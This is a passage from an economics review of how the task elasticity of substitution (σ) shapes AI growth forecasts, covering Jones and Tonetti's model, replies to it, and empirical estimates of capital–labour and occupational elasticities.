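Disputing σ therefore does little to support the view that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. σ also matters little for larger effects over a few years. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, productivity rises by 13.4% by 2030 in a full model with a σ of 0.5, while simply multiplying the inputs gives 14.4%, according to the MIT Stone Center.

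σ becomes important when AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free. If it did that for the whole 60% of GDP that Aghion and Bunel consider exposed, output would rise 3.7-fold at a σ of 0.3 and just over sixfold at 0.5. Acemoglu's inputs are far from that case. They describe the AI of 2024, applied to less than 5% of GDP at a moderate saving.

### Measuring what past automation did

Jones and Tonetti look decades ahead, and they begin by working out how much automation contributed to past growth. In Jones and Tonetti's draft of March 2026, growth in total factor productivity has two parts:

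$$\text{TFP growth} = b + s_K\,d$$

Here $d$ is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The baseline $b$ covers people getting better at their tasks and anything that affects all tasks at once, such as better or worse management of resources.

Nobody can observe $b$ directly. Labour's effective productivity in US private business grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023, but part of that came from automation, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. That part is at least $x/(1-\sigma)$, where x is the automation rate, so

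$$b \le 2.3\% - \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

With x at 1.7% and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, the baseline is at most −0.1% a year. Almost all of the 1.2% annual growth in total factor productivity must then have come from machines, so machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The inequality holds only if the tasks that machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task still left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox: work that people find hard, such as inverting a matrix, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. When tasks are complements, the work people are worst at uses the most labour, so machines would tend to take over labour-intensive tasks first. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining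 one, the effect on the accounts would be the same as halving x.

The value of x comes from ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it for 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could do and that already existed decades ago. For private business, the estimated share of tasks that are automated rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true share in 2023 were 64%, x would be half as large. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in the results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

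### When automation explains more than all growth

Jones and Tonetti calculate from these accounts that the business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Capital would then have earned almost none of private business income by 2023, compared with its actual share of 42%. The table gives the minimum loss in total factor productivity growth for each sector.

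| Sector | Automation stops in | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

Private business loses more than most of its parts, mainly because its automation stops 37 years earlier. Farming loses less because capital already earned much of farming's income and machines had a smaller advantage over people.

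Automation matters more when σ is higher because the accounts have to match the growth that actually happened. A higher σ raises $x/(1-\sigma)$, which leaves less for the baseline and implies that machines improved faster. Stopping their spread therefore reduces growth by more, even though a higher σ should by itself make a fixed set of automated tasks less of a constraint.

At a σ of 0.5, the baseline for private business is −0.9% a year. Without further automation, productivity would have fallen by about 0.4% a year and ended roughly a quarter below its 1950 level. A loss above 100% is therefore possible, but only if people got steadily worse at their work or something else lowered productivity for seven decades. Jones and Tonetti mention a growing misallocation of resources as a possible cause.

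This is some evidence against a σ of 0.5, but it depends on x. The January draft also reports results for a σ of 0.5 with half the measured automation rate. The baseline was then a reasonable 0.7% a year, and stopping automation removed at least 45% of growth. So the 134% figure counts against combining a σ of 0.5 with an x of 1.7%, and either number could be wrong. Even a σ of 0.3 fits somewhat awkwardly. If people improved by 0.5% a year, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their forecasts, σ would have to be below 0.1 unless something else was also lowering productivity.

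### One elasticity, two futures

The forecasts add the feedback between research and automation described earlier. The economy in these forecasts spends fixed shares of its output on research and on new capital.

Jones and Tonetti run the model twice with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. In the first run, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its earlier trend. In the second run, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth is just under 10% by 2040, when income per person is 2.4 times its trend level, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

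The difference between these two futures comes entirely from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 has a much smaller effect over the same period. This change lifts growth after fifty years from 3.2% to 4.7%, according to the rough equation used earlier for the business-sector case.

Jones and Tonetti treat the two runs as extremes and expect something in between. But the second, the computer-industry run, is extreme only by historical standards. It starts with an x of about 4% a year. Steady growth of 30% at a σ of 0.3 would need an x of 21%, and Tadepalli's conversion of time horizons gives an x of 49% or more for AI research. A forecaster who expects AI to automate most work within a decade or two would consider even this run slow.

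### From 0.5 to 0.3

σ changed between drafts. The January draft used 0.5, a common choice in research on tasks, and Jones was still presenting its results in February. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave on 12 February, likewise reports machines improving 5% a year faster than people. By the end of March σ was 0.3, which they justified with estimates of the capital–labour elasticity.

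| | January draft | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 6.2 points a year | 3.6 points a year |
| Growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least | 134% | 87% |
| Income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% |
| Income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% |
| Long run, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Growth explodes | Growth settles at 19% a year |

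The new σ changed the account of the past and the very distant future, but it made little difference to income in 2060. (This isn't a clean test, because Jones and Tonetti refitted several other inputs at the same time.)

Later revisions suggest the same thing. In slides from May 2026, Jones projects income 15% above trend in 2060 if past patterns continue. The fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% growth in 2040, up from just under 10% in March. A July post about the paper on the blog Bayesian Investor quotes the same 13% and gives the elasticity as 0.2. If that elasticity is right, the fast forecast rose even though the elasticity fell, so changes in other inputs must have outweighed the lower elasticity. Jones and Tonetti published a further version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November 2026.

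### Bottlenecks in research

If AI could speed up research without limit, new ideas might remove the bottlenecks elsewhere. But Benjamin Jones, who worked with Aghion and Charles Jones on the 2017 task model, argued in 2025 that research has its own bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his argument as saying that research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. For example, Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

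Benjamin Jones uses cost shares, so the ceiling formula for spending applies. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for half of research spending, while the rest of the work stays as it is. Research output then rises by 35% at a σ of 0.3 and doubles at 0.5. With Erdil and Besiroglu's return to research of 0.32, this eventually raises productivity by about 10% and 25%, respectively. If the freed scientists and equipment move to the other half of the work, the productivity gains are 37% and 56%.

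These are large gains for an economy that grows by 2% a year, but they happen only once. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of it, and the same is true of the economy as a whole. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu had already shown in 2024 how growth could stay steady while automation was far from complete. In their model, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income and improving the machines lowers it, so the two effects can balance.

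### Replies to Jones and Tonetti

Coey (2026) considers the paper a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect fast growth. His essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, appeared on 11 March and responds to the paper's January draft.

His first objection is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding production back. Firms do have those reasons, but they also had them between 1950 and 2023, so the historical automation rate already includes the results of targeted research. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to target than they used to be.

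Coey also points out that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems improving AI. Davidson and colleagues' model partly addresses this by separating software research from hardware research, but its explosive results come from setting σ at 1.

He then questions whether the equation for research will stay the same once AI does much of the research. AI might make it easier to build on earlier discoveries, which would raise φ. If φ rose from −2 to −1, the feedback in the March draft would rise from just below the threshold for explosive growth to about 40% above it. That wouldn't necessarily bring fast growth soon, since the January draft had feedback about that strong and income was only 19% above trend in 2060.

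A direct boost to research raises income faster. In January, Jones and Tonetti simulated a one-time 25% increase in research productivity, and income after twenty years was 22% above trend instead of 4%. They called the size of the boost somewhat arbitrary. Their March draft, which came 18 days after Coey's essay, replaced this experiment with the computer-industry run. That partly addresses his complaint that decades of old data can't reflect what AI has done in the past few years.

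Coey's fourth suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti already partly address this by showing that if a new method can fully replace the old ways of doing a task, adding it has the same effect as making the existing machines or people better at that task. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth mainly by raising x, and how much they speed it up depends on how many of the remaining tasks they can perform.

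His last point concerns tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assign each task entirely to one or the other, so a better computer never makes a person better at a task that only people do. If AI tools helped people with those tasks, the slowest part of the economy would speed up. This could matter a lot in an economy where some tasks always need people, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% a year for that rate by introspection. If the rate were 2%, such an economy would keep growing at about today's pace.

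Bayesian Investor disagrees on a more basic point and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The essay disputes that there is a long tail of tasks that machines will be slow to take over. It argues that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effects. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person around 2030, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to when such robots will arrive.

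The essay attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to σ and hardly at all to the automation rate. The two runs of the model don't support this, since they share a σ but differ enormously in growth. At the σ of 0.2 that the essay cites, an x of 2% gives growth of 2.5% a year. Raising σ to 0.5 with the same x would increase growth to only 4%, while 30% growth at the original σ would need an x of 24%. The essay's argument is better supported when it focuses on robots and the speed of automation.

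It also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck, and predicts that energy will be among the next limits. But if energy is scarce and other inputs can't easily replace it, output still depends on an elasticity, in this case the one between energy and other inputs. Removing people from production makes σ irrelevant only if investment can expand all the other inputs.

Jones had already given a reason to doubt such early dates for robots. In his May slides, he notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 driverless race. Bayesian Investor answers doubts about robots' dexterity by citing recent demonstrations of robots handling objects. Those show that the software is improving, but they are weak evidence of how soon factories could build enough robots to do a large share of the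 world's physical work.

In the published version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (summer 2026), Jones writes that growth might even exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He has been an Anthropic employee since 30 June, but finished the essay before the company approached him about a job.

Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and still expect single-digit growth for the next 10 to 15 years. They list five conditions for double-digit growth:

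- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

Only the second is directly about substitution. Bayesian Investor defends the first, but even if robots arrive on the essay's schedule, Moll and Imas could still expect slower growth because of the other four. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

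## From capital–labour elasticities to task elasticities

Forecasters mostly borrow their values for the task elasticity (σ) from research on a different question, which is how readily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti defend their 0.3 with estimates of this kind, and Erdil and Besiroglu took their range of 0.45 to 0.87 from them. Economists call the quantity in these studies the capital–labour elasticity:

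$$\sigma_{KL} = \frac{d\ln(K/L)}{d\ln(w/r)}$$

Here $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. If $\sigma_{KL}$ is 0.5 and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 5% more capital per worker. The definition doesn't involve tasks, so a forecaster needs a further argument to get from $\sigma_{KL}$ to σ.

### Six decades of estimates

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the capital–labour elasticity from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9 if every study counts equally, but they argue that publication bias makes it far too high. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers who find one tend to change their method or leave the result out. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible, so they publish it. After correcting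 for publication bias, they get an average of about 0.5 with most of their methods.

Two more choices lower the estimate from 0.5 to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti cite. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, because countries with high wages often have better technology too. They also prefer studies that use the cost of capital. Studies that look only at how firms respond to wages tend to report values almost 0.3 higher. Other economists might choose differently, and with country-level data the preferred estimate rises back to 0.5. Even with all their preferred methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.60.

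Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, reviewed 2,419 US estimates and put the long-run value for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Both teams reject a value of 1, but they disagree about why studies differ. Knoblach and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how researchers model technical progress, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that such assumptions have little systematic effect.

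Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built up an estimate of the capital–labour elasticity from data on individual US factories. Wages differ a lot between parts of the country, while machines cost roughly the same everywhere, so they compared factories in the same industry across areas. They found an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 for a typical plant. High wages could partly reflect better local technology, so they also used wage differences that come from climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, and got similar results.

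The value for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines gain customers from factories that rely on workers, so the sector becomes more capital-intensive even if no factory changes how it works. In its simplest form, Oberfield and Raval's formula for this is

$$\sigma_{KL} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}} + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

where ε measures how strongly business moves between plants when their relative costs change. The index χ measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs. It is 0 if they are all alike and 1 if each plant uses only capital or only labour. In 1987, the plant elasticity averaged 0.43, χ about 0.1 and ε about 2.9, which gives 0.68 for a typical industry.

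The gap between a single plant's elasticity and the whole economy's can be much wider than this. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy could have an elasticity of 1 even if no plant in it could replace any workers with machines. This requires a particular spread of productivity across plants, and the US factories in Oberfield and Raval's data are too similar to produce his result.

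Estimated elasticities are also higher in the long run than in the short run. Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over several years and found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. These figures leave out customers switching between plants, and plants opening or closing. In Gechert and colleagues' review, explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones, which puts them close to zero.

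### Substitution or technical progress

Suppose firms use more machines per worker than they did thirty years ago. They may have responded to higher wages, or new technology may have changed how much of each input they need. In 1978, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that data on output, inputs and their prices cannot separate these explanations without further assumptions. Let $b$ be how much faster technical progress raises the effectiveness of labour than that of capital. Then

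$$g_{K/L} = \sigma_{KL}\,g_{w/r} + (1-\sigma_{KL})\,b$$

where $g_{K/L}$ is the growth of capital relative to labour and $g_{w/r}$ is the growth of wages relative to the cost of capital.

Young (2025) reports in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity* that from 1987 to 2021 capital in the US private sector grew 1.7% a year faster than labour, and wages grew 0.9% a year faster than the cost of capital. These averages fit equally well with an elasticity of 0.3 if $b$ is 2.0 percentage points a year, 0.5 if $b$ is 2.5 points, or about 1.9 if technical progress favours neither input.

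Every estimate therefore depends on some assumption about technology. Oberfield and Raval assume that factories in high-wage and low-wage areas have access to similar technology, once they allow for the reasons wages differ. Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and materials are unrelated to one another, and estimates an elasticity of about 0.5. Young calls this assumption heroic, but relaxing it changes the main results only a little. Jones and Tonetti give Young's range as 0.4 to 0.5.

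With an elasticity of 0.5, Young's figures imply that capital became about 0.9% less productive each year, even though machines were visibly improving. Young suggests that automation explains this, as do Jones and Tonetti. When σ is below 1 and machines take over more tasks, the same capital is spread over more work, so each unit seems to achieve less. If that is right, the historical data on capital and labour already reflect a good deal of automation, which makes it harder to estimate σ from them.

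### Why σ could be lower than the measured value

The task model shows what automation does to the measurement. With a share β of tasks automated, firms hire workers and machines until their prices match what they add to output. In the simple version of the model, where one unit of either input does one unit of a task, this gives

$$\frac{K}{L} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

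If β is fixed, a 1% rise in relative wages raises capital per worker by σ percent, so the capital–labour elasticity equals σ. Firms can then respond only by using more of the tasks that machines do and less of the tasks that people do, and σ measures how easily they can substitute one for the other.

In practice, machines are better at some tasks than at others, and firms are close to indifferent about who should do a few of them. Higher wages tip those tasks to machines. If they are typical in how much capital and labour they use, then

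$$\sigma_{KL} = \sigma + \frac{1}{\beta(1-\beta)}\cdot\frac{d\beta}{d\ln(w/r)}$$

The extra term cannot be negative, because higher wages never make firms move tasks from machines back to people. The capital–labour elasticity is therefore an upper bound on σ, which is Jones and Tonetti's main argument for a σ of 0.3. They cite Gechert and colleagues' mean of 0.3 and the higher values from Young and from Oberfield and Raval, and treat all of them as upper bounds.

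The extra term can be large even if few tasks switch. Suppose 80% of tasks are automated, close to Jones and Tonetti's estimate for 2023. If a 10% rise in relative wages moves 0.3% of all tasks to machines, a σ of 0.3 would produce a measured elasticity of 0.5. If it moves 0.8% of all tasks, a σ of zero would produce the same measured elasticity.

Jones and Tonetti's argument for a σ of 0.3 doesn't include an estimate of how many tasks switch. If Gechert and colleagues' 0.3 is the true capital–labour elasticity, σ should be lower than 0.3, perhaps much lower. If the true elasticity is 0.5 to 0.7, a σ of 0.3 assumes that task switching accounts for 0.2 to 0.4 of it. That is plausible, but so are other values, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth eventually explodes once σ exceeds about 0.32.

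Short-run estimates of the capital–labour elasticity, which range from about zero to 0.2, are weak evidence that σ is near zero. Firms have little time to reassign tasks in the short run, which should bring these estimates closer to σ. But firms also need time to buy and install machines for tasks that are already automated, and this lowers the estimates for a reason unrelated to σ.

Forecasting models usually let the automated share of tasks rise separately, through the automation rate. If forecasters also set σ equal to a long-run capital–labour elasticity, they count some automation twice, because that elasticity already includes it. Under the task model's assumptions, Erdil and Besiroglu's range of 0.45 to 0.87 is therefore too high for σ, but estimating the excess requires knowing how readily tasks switch between capital and labour.

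### Why σ could be higher

Jones and Tonetti's bound requires each task to use either people or machines, but much real work, such as driving a lorry or running a train, needs both. Suppose an economy moves all its goods by road or rail, and both use capital and labour in the same fixed proportions. A rise in wages then raises the prices of road and rail by the same amount, so nobody switches between them and capital per worker doesn't change. The capital–labour elasticity is zero, even if customers would readily switch when only one price changed.

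Oberfield and Raval's formula applies here if tasks take the place of plants. ε then becomes the task elasticity σ, and the plant elasticity becomes the ease of replacing people with machines within a task. When every task uses only people or only machines, χ is 1 and the capital–labour elasticity equals σ, as in Jones and Tonetti's model with β fixed. When tasks mix the two inputs, χ is lower, and the lower it is, the more the measured elasticity reflects substitution within tasks. For example, if χ is 0.5 and the elasticity within tasks is 0.1, a measured capital–labour elasticity of 0.5 implies a σ of 0.9.

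Similarly, in the factory data, the elasticity of substitution between plants was 2.9 in 1987, but the typical industry's capital–labour elasticity was only 0.68 because most plants used a similar mix of capital and labour. The 2.9 isn't an estimate of σ, since products from rival factories replace each other far more easily than the steps needed to make one product. But it does show that a low capital–labour elasticity can exist alongside easy substitution between the units being compared.

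So σ could be higher or lower than the measured value. It is lower if firms readily switch whole tasks to machines, and it can be higher if most tasks need people and machines together. The all-or-nothing assumption seems reasonable for work such as threshing grain or inverting a matrix, which machines now do with little help. It fits office work less well, because a person and a computer often do a task together.

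### Capital outside the task list

*GATE* puts substitution in a different part of the model. Its default ρ of −0.65, or a σ of 0.61, is close to the middle of Knoblach and colleagues' range of 0.45 to 0.87 when the midpoint is calculated on the ρ scale. The ends of that range correspond to ρ values of −1.22 and −0.15, which average −0.69, or a σ of 0.59. Averaging the elasticities themselves would give 0.66. These differences are small compared with the width of the range.

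A larger problem is that the capital–labour estimates and *GATE*'s ρ describe different kinds of substitution. In *GATE*, ρ applies only between labour tasks, and the model combines labour with capital in a separate step. As long as people do all the labour tasks, that step alone determines how easily capital replaces labour. An economist measuring the capital–labour elasticity would get the same answer whether ρ was −5 or −0.1, so the capital–labour studies cannot reveal ρ, even in an economy that works exactly as the model assumes.

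A forecaster who uses those studies to set ρ has to assume that checking an invoice replaces driving a van about as easily as machines in general replace workers in general, and there is no strong reason to expect this. The estimates do apply to the step that combines labour with capital. Many economic models use an elasticity of 1 there because it simplifies the mathematics, although both meta-analyses reject that value. A forecaster who uses 1 between capital and labour but 0.61 between labour tasks is applying the capital–labour evidence to the wrong part of the model.

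The choice matters when AI makes labour plentiful. At an elasticity of 1, more digital workers can keep raising output even with the same buildings and machinery. At 0.5, output soon reaches a limit unless the economy builds more capital, much as in Davidson's model, where GDP can rise only about fourfold. According to *GATE*'s documentation, the model allows only limited flexibility in how labour tasks and capital substitute for each other.

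Jones and Tonetti avoid this mismatch because people and machines in their model compete for the same tasks, and σ governs substitution between those tasks. Their approach requires the all-or-nothing assumption, but the measured quantity has a definite relationship to the one they want.

### When a task becomes a thousand times cheaper

The price changes behind these estimates are small compared with those AI might cause. Over the 34 years in Young's data, wages rose by about 36% relative to the cost of capital. If AI made a task a thousand times cheaper, the price change would be more than twenty times as large on a logarithmic scale. Oberfield and Raval define their elasticity only as the response to a small change in prices and don't claim it holds for large ones.

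The CES formula uses the same elasticity at every price. Growiec and Mućk (2015) relaxed this restriction by building production functions whose elasticity varies, for example with capital per worker, and fitted them to post-war US data. These functions describe past changes more flexibly, but predictions far outside the range of past prices still depend on the shape the modeller chose.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose tasks accounting for a third of spending become ten times cheaper while σ stays at 0.5. If the freed workers and machines move to other tasks, output rises to 1.7 times its initial level. Now suppose the same tasks become another hundred times cheaper, but σ may no longer be 0.5.

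| σ during the hundredfold fall | Final output, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 |

Even a perfect measurement of σ during the tenfold fall could not have distinguished these futures. A drop in σ from 0.5 to 0.2 makes little difference, because output was already approaching its ceiling. A rise above 1 removes the ceiling and nearly quadruples final output. Extrapolating from small price changes is therefore riskier when forecasting slow growth than when forecasting fast growth, at least if σ is as likely to rise as to fall.

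It is hard to judge whether it is equally likely to do so. People usually put a cheaper service to its most valuable uses first. Once software has checked every invoice twice, a further fall in the price of checking adds almost nothing, so σ could fall. But very low prices could lead firms to redesign their work around whatever has become cheap, which would raise σ. Oberfield and Raval consider a related case, in which a change in wages also leads inventors to develop different technologies. They show that the long-run capital–labour elasticity then lies between their estimate and 1, so in their model this process alone can't push it above 1.

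In their formula, the capital–labour elasticity could also rise if AI let some factories run almost without staff while their competitors still needed many workers. Suppose this raised χ from 0.1 to 0.5. With the other figures for 1987 unchanged, the elasticity of a typical industry would go from 0.68 to about 1.7, although neither the plants nor their customers had become more flexible. The effect would be much weaker if entire industries went without staff while others could not, because customers switch between industries much less easily than between plants in the same industry. Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of demand between industries at about 1.

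The measured capital–labour elasticity varied even before advanced AI. Oberfield and Raval estimate that it fell from 0.72 to 0.54 in US manufacturing between 1987 and 2007. A 2014 version of their *Micro Data and Macro Technology* also reports substantially higher values in less-developed countries. A forecaster who applies one value to the whole world for several decades assumes more stability than these estimates show.

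The price of computing has already collapsed, yet by Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers' share of US business income has fallen only from 4.3% to 3.0% since about 2000. If computing became a hundred times cheaper over that period, a cautious figure, and computers kept doing the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their share to about 0.2%. Under the same assumptions, a share of 3.0% implies a σ of about 0.9. Alternatively, σ may be low, and computers kept their share by taking over many new tasks. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how many tasks computers took over, which also accounts for the difference between the capital–labour elasticity and σ in Jones and Tonetti's model.

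## Direct estimates of substitution between tasks

Economists can also estimate substitution between kinds of work without starting from the capital–labour elasticity. Few datasets record individual tasks, so economists mostly compare occupations. For example, they might estimate how much more bookkeeping the economy uses when it becomes cheaper relative to driving. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) compares groups of workers within firms. *Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2011) compares occupations within industries, and *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, 2023) compares them across the whole US economy.

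| | What can replace what | Data | Elasticity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum | Three groups of workers within a firm | Denmark, 1995–2015 | 0.49 | 0.31–0.67 |
| Goos and colleagues, lowest | Occupations within an industry | 16 European countries, 1993–2006 | 0.53 | 0.28–0.78 |
| Goos and colleagues, highest | Occupations within an industry | 8 European countries, 1993–2006 | 0.80 | 0.35–1.25 |
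| Caunedo and colleagues | Nine groups of occupations across the economy | United States, 1984–2015 | 1.34 | 1.22–1.46 |

The estimates are higher when they cover more of the economy. Growth models mostly use a task elasticity (σ) of 0.3 to 0.6. This range fits the estimates for firms and some of those for industries, but it is far below the estimate for the whole economy.

### Groups of workers within a firm

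Humlum's data link Danish workers to their employers. He sorts the workers into production workers, tech workers such as engineers and technicians, and everyone else, and looks at how the mix in a firm changes with relative wages:

$$\ln\frac{L_1}{L_2} = -\sigma\,\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} + \ln\frac{z_1}{z_2}$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the amounts of two kinds of labour, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their wages, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ measure how productive each kind is in that firm. Nobody observes $z$, which is a problem because a firm that gets better at using engineers may hire more of them and also pay them more, making it look as if higher wages don't discourage hiring. Humlum therefore uses wages and hiring decisions from the year before, which can't have been a response to unforeseen changes in productivity.

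Humlum's estimate is 0.49, so a 10% rise in the relative wages of production workers leads firms to use about 5% fewer of them relative to other staff. An earlier draft gives the same estimate, with a standard error of 0.09, from a sample limited to firms without industrial robots. Humlum knew of no previous firm-level estimate of substitution between workers' tasks.

The estimate of 0.49 is close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, but it isn't quite the same quantity. Each of the three groups does many different tasks. If higher wages lead a firm to move some production tasks to machines or engineers, the estimate includes that switching, and σ with a fixed division of tasks would be lower than 0.49. We also can't tell from the data how easily a firm substitutes one production task for another.

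### Occupations within an industry

Goos and colleagues treat each of 21 occupations as producing one task, with help from machines or workers abroad. European surveys measure wages by occupation rather poorly, so they estimate σ from industry costs instead. For example, if hotels' other inputs become more expensive while receptionists' wages stay the same, and this raises the industry's overall costs by 1%, hotels should use σ percent more receptionists to produce the same output.

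They estimate this in three ways:

- With eight countries, using data on capital to correct for errors in measured output, σ is 0.80.
- With all 16 countries, assuming that doubling all inputs doubles output, σ is 0.53.
- When they also use changes in the numbers of women and migrants in the workforce to isolate wage changes that come from labour supply, σ is 0.66, with a standard error of 0.09.

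The 2011 paper's cost measure is a weak point. It uses costs per euro of output, which is one minus the profit margin, so it doesn't change if an industry's costs and prices both rise by 10%. In the published version, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) extended the data to 2010, and in its online appendix they divide costs by the volume of output, which removes this problem. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, give the published estimate as 0.90.

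In the 2011 paper, Goos and colleagues also find an elasticity within tasks of 1.2 in one version and 9.1 in another, both higher than their σ. This favours Jones and Tonetti's view that capital–labour estimates overstate σ, over the possibility that they understate it because people and machines are hard to swap within a task. The support is weak, though, because the elasticity varies so much between versions.

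### Occupations across the economy

Caunedo and colleagues use differences in the tools that occupations need. Computers became cheaper much faster than most machinery, so the cost of some kinds of work fell faster than that of others. They infer the price of a unit of managing or selling, which nobody observes, from equipment costs, equipment per worker and a model of how people choose occupations. They then check whether economy-wide spending rose or fell on the occupations whose output became cheaper.

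Caunedo and colleagues find that when an occupation's output becomes relatively cheaper, spending shifts toward it, which is the opposite of the Baumol effect. A simple regression gives an elasticity of substitution between occupations of 1.11. But changes in demand also affect prices, so they prefer an estimate that uses only the price changes that come from equipment, holding each occupation's mix of tools as it was in 1984. This raises the elasticity to 1.34.

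The 95% range of 1.22 to 1.46 understates the uncertainty because it covers only sampling error. The estimate from the simple regression falls outside it. Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel got about 1.8 with the same method and a simpler assumption about how occupations combine labour and equipment. Lee and Shin (2017), in *Horizontal and Vertical Polarization*, also modelled occupations and industries together. Caunedo and colleagues report that this line of work, which uses data on computers, puts the elasticity below 1.

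### Why the answer depends on the level

Goos and colleagues give the example of a hamburger, which needs one bun and one patty whatever they cost. A café that sells only hamburgers therefore cannot replace baking with grilling, and its elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is zero.

Suppose the café also sells toasted sandwiches, and customers spend the same amount on each dish. Grilling makes up 80% of the cost of a hamburger and 20% of the cost of a sandwich, and baking makes up the rest. If grilling becomes 1% cheaper, hamburgers become 0.8% cheaper and sandwiches 0.2% cheaper. If the elasticity between the two dishes is 3, the café sells about 1.8% more hamburgers relative to sandwiches and uses about 1.1% more grilling relative to baking. The café as a whole therefore has an elasticity of about 1.1 between the two tasks, even though the recipes haven't changed.

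Oberfield and Raval's formula for factories also covers this case, with products in place of plants:

$$\sigma_{\text{economy}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{product}} + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the elasticity between products, and χ, which again runs from 0 to 1, measures how much products differ in the tasks they need. In the café, χ is 0.36. If the cook could also adjust the recipes, with an elasticity of 0.5 within each dish, the café's elasticity would be 1.4. If the cook could still do this but customers were less willing to switch dishes, with an ε of 1, it would fall to 0.68.

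So the estimates for Europe and the United States may not conflict. In one version of their model, Althoff and Reichardt use elasticities of 0.90 between occupations within an industry, 2.98 between similar industries and 1.01 between broad sectors. With 0.90 within industries and 2.98 between them, an economy-wide elasticity of 1.34 requires a χ of about 0.2, meaning that industries differ moderately in the occupations they employ. (This is only a rough check, because the formula is for two kinds of work and leaves out the broad sectors.)

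However, substitution gets harder again when the units are whole sectors. People readily switch between similar products, but more food is a poor replacement for health care. If AI made everything in one sector cheap, the relevant elasticity would be closer to 1.01 than to 2.98.

### Which level a growth model needs

A growth model with a single σ combines every task in the economy, so its σ should reflect changes in what people buy as well as in how firms work. This seems to favour the economy-wide estimates, but they describe what happens when a whole occupation becomes cheaper. If AI takes over some tasks in every occupation, switching between occupations can't do much to reduce the need for the tasks that remain.

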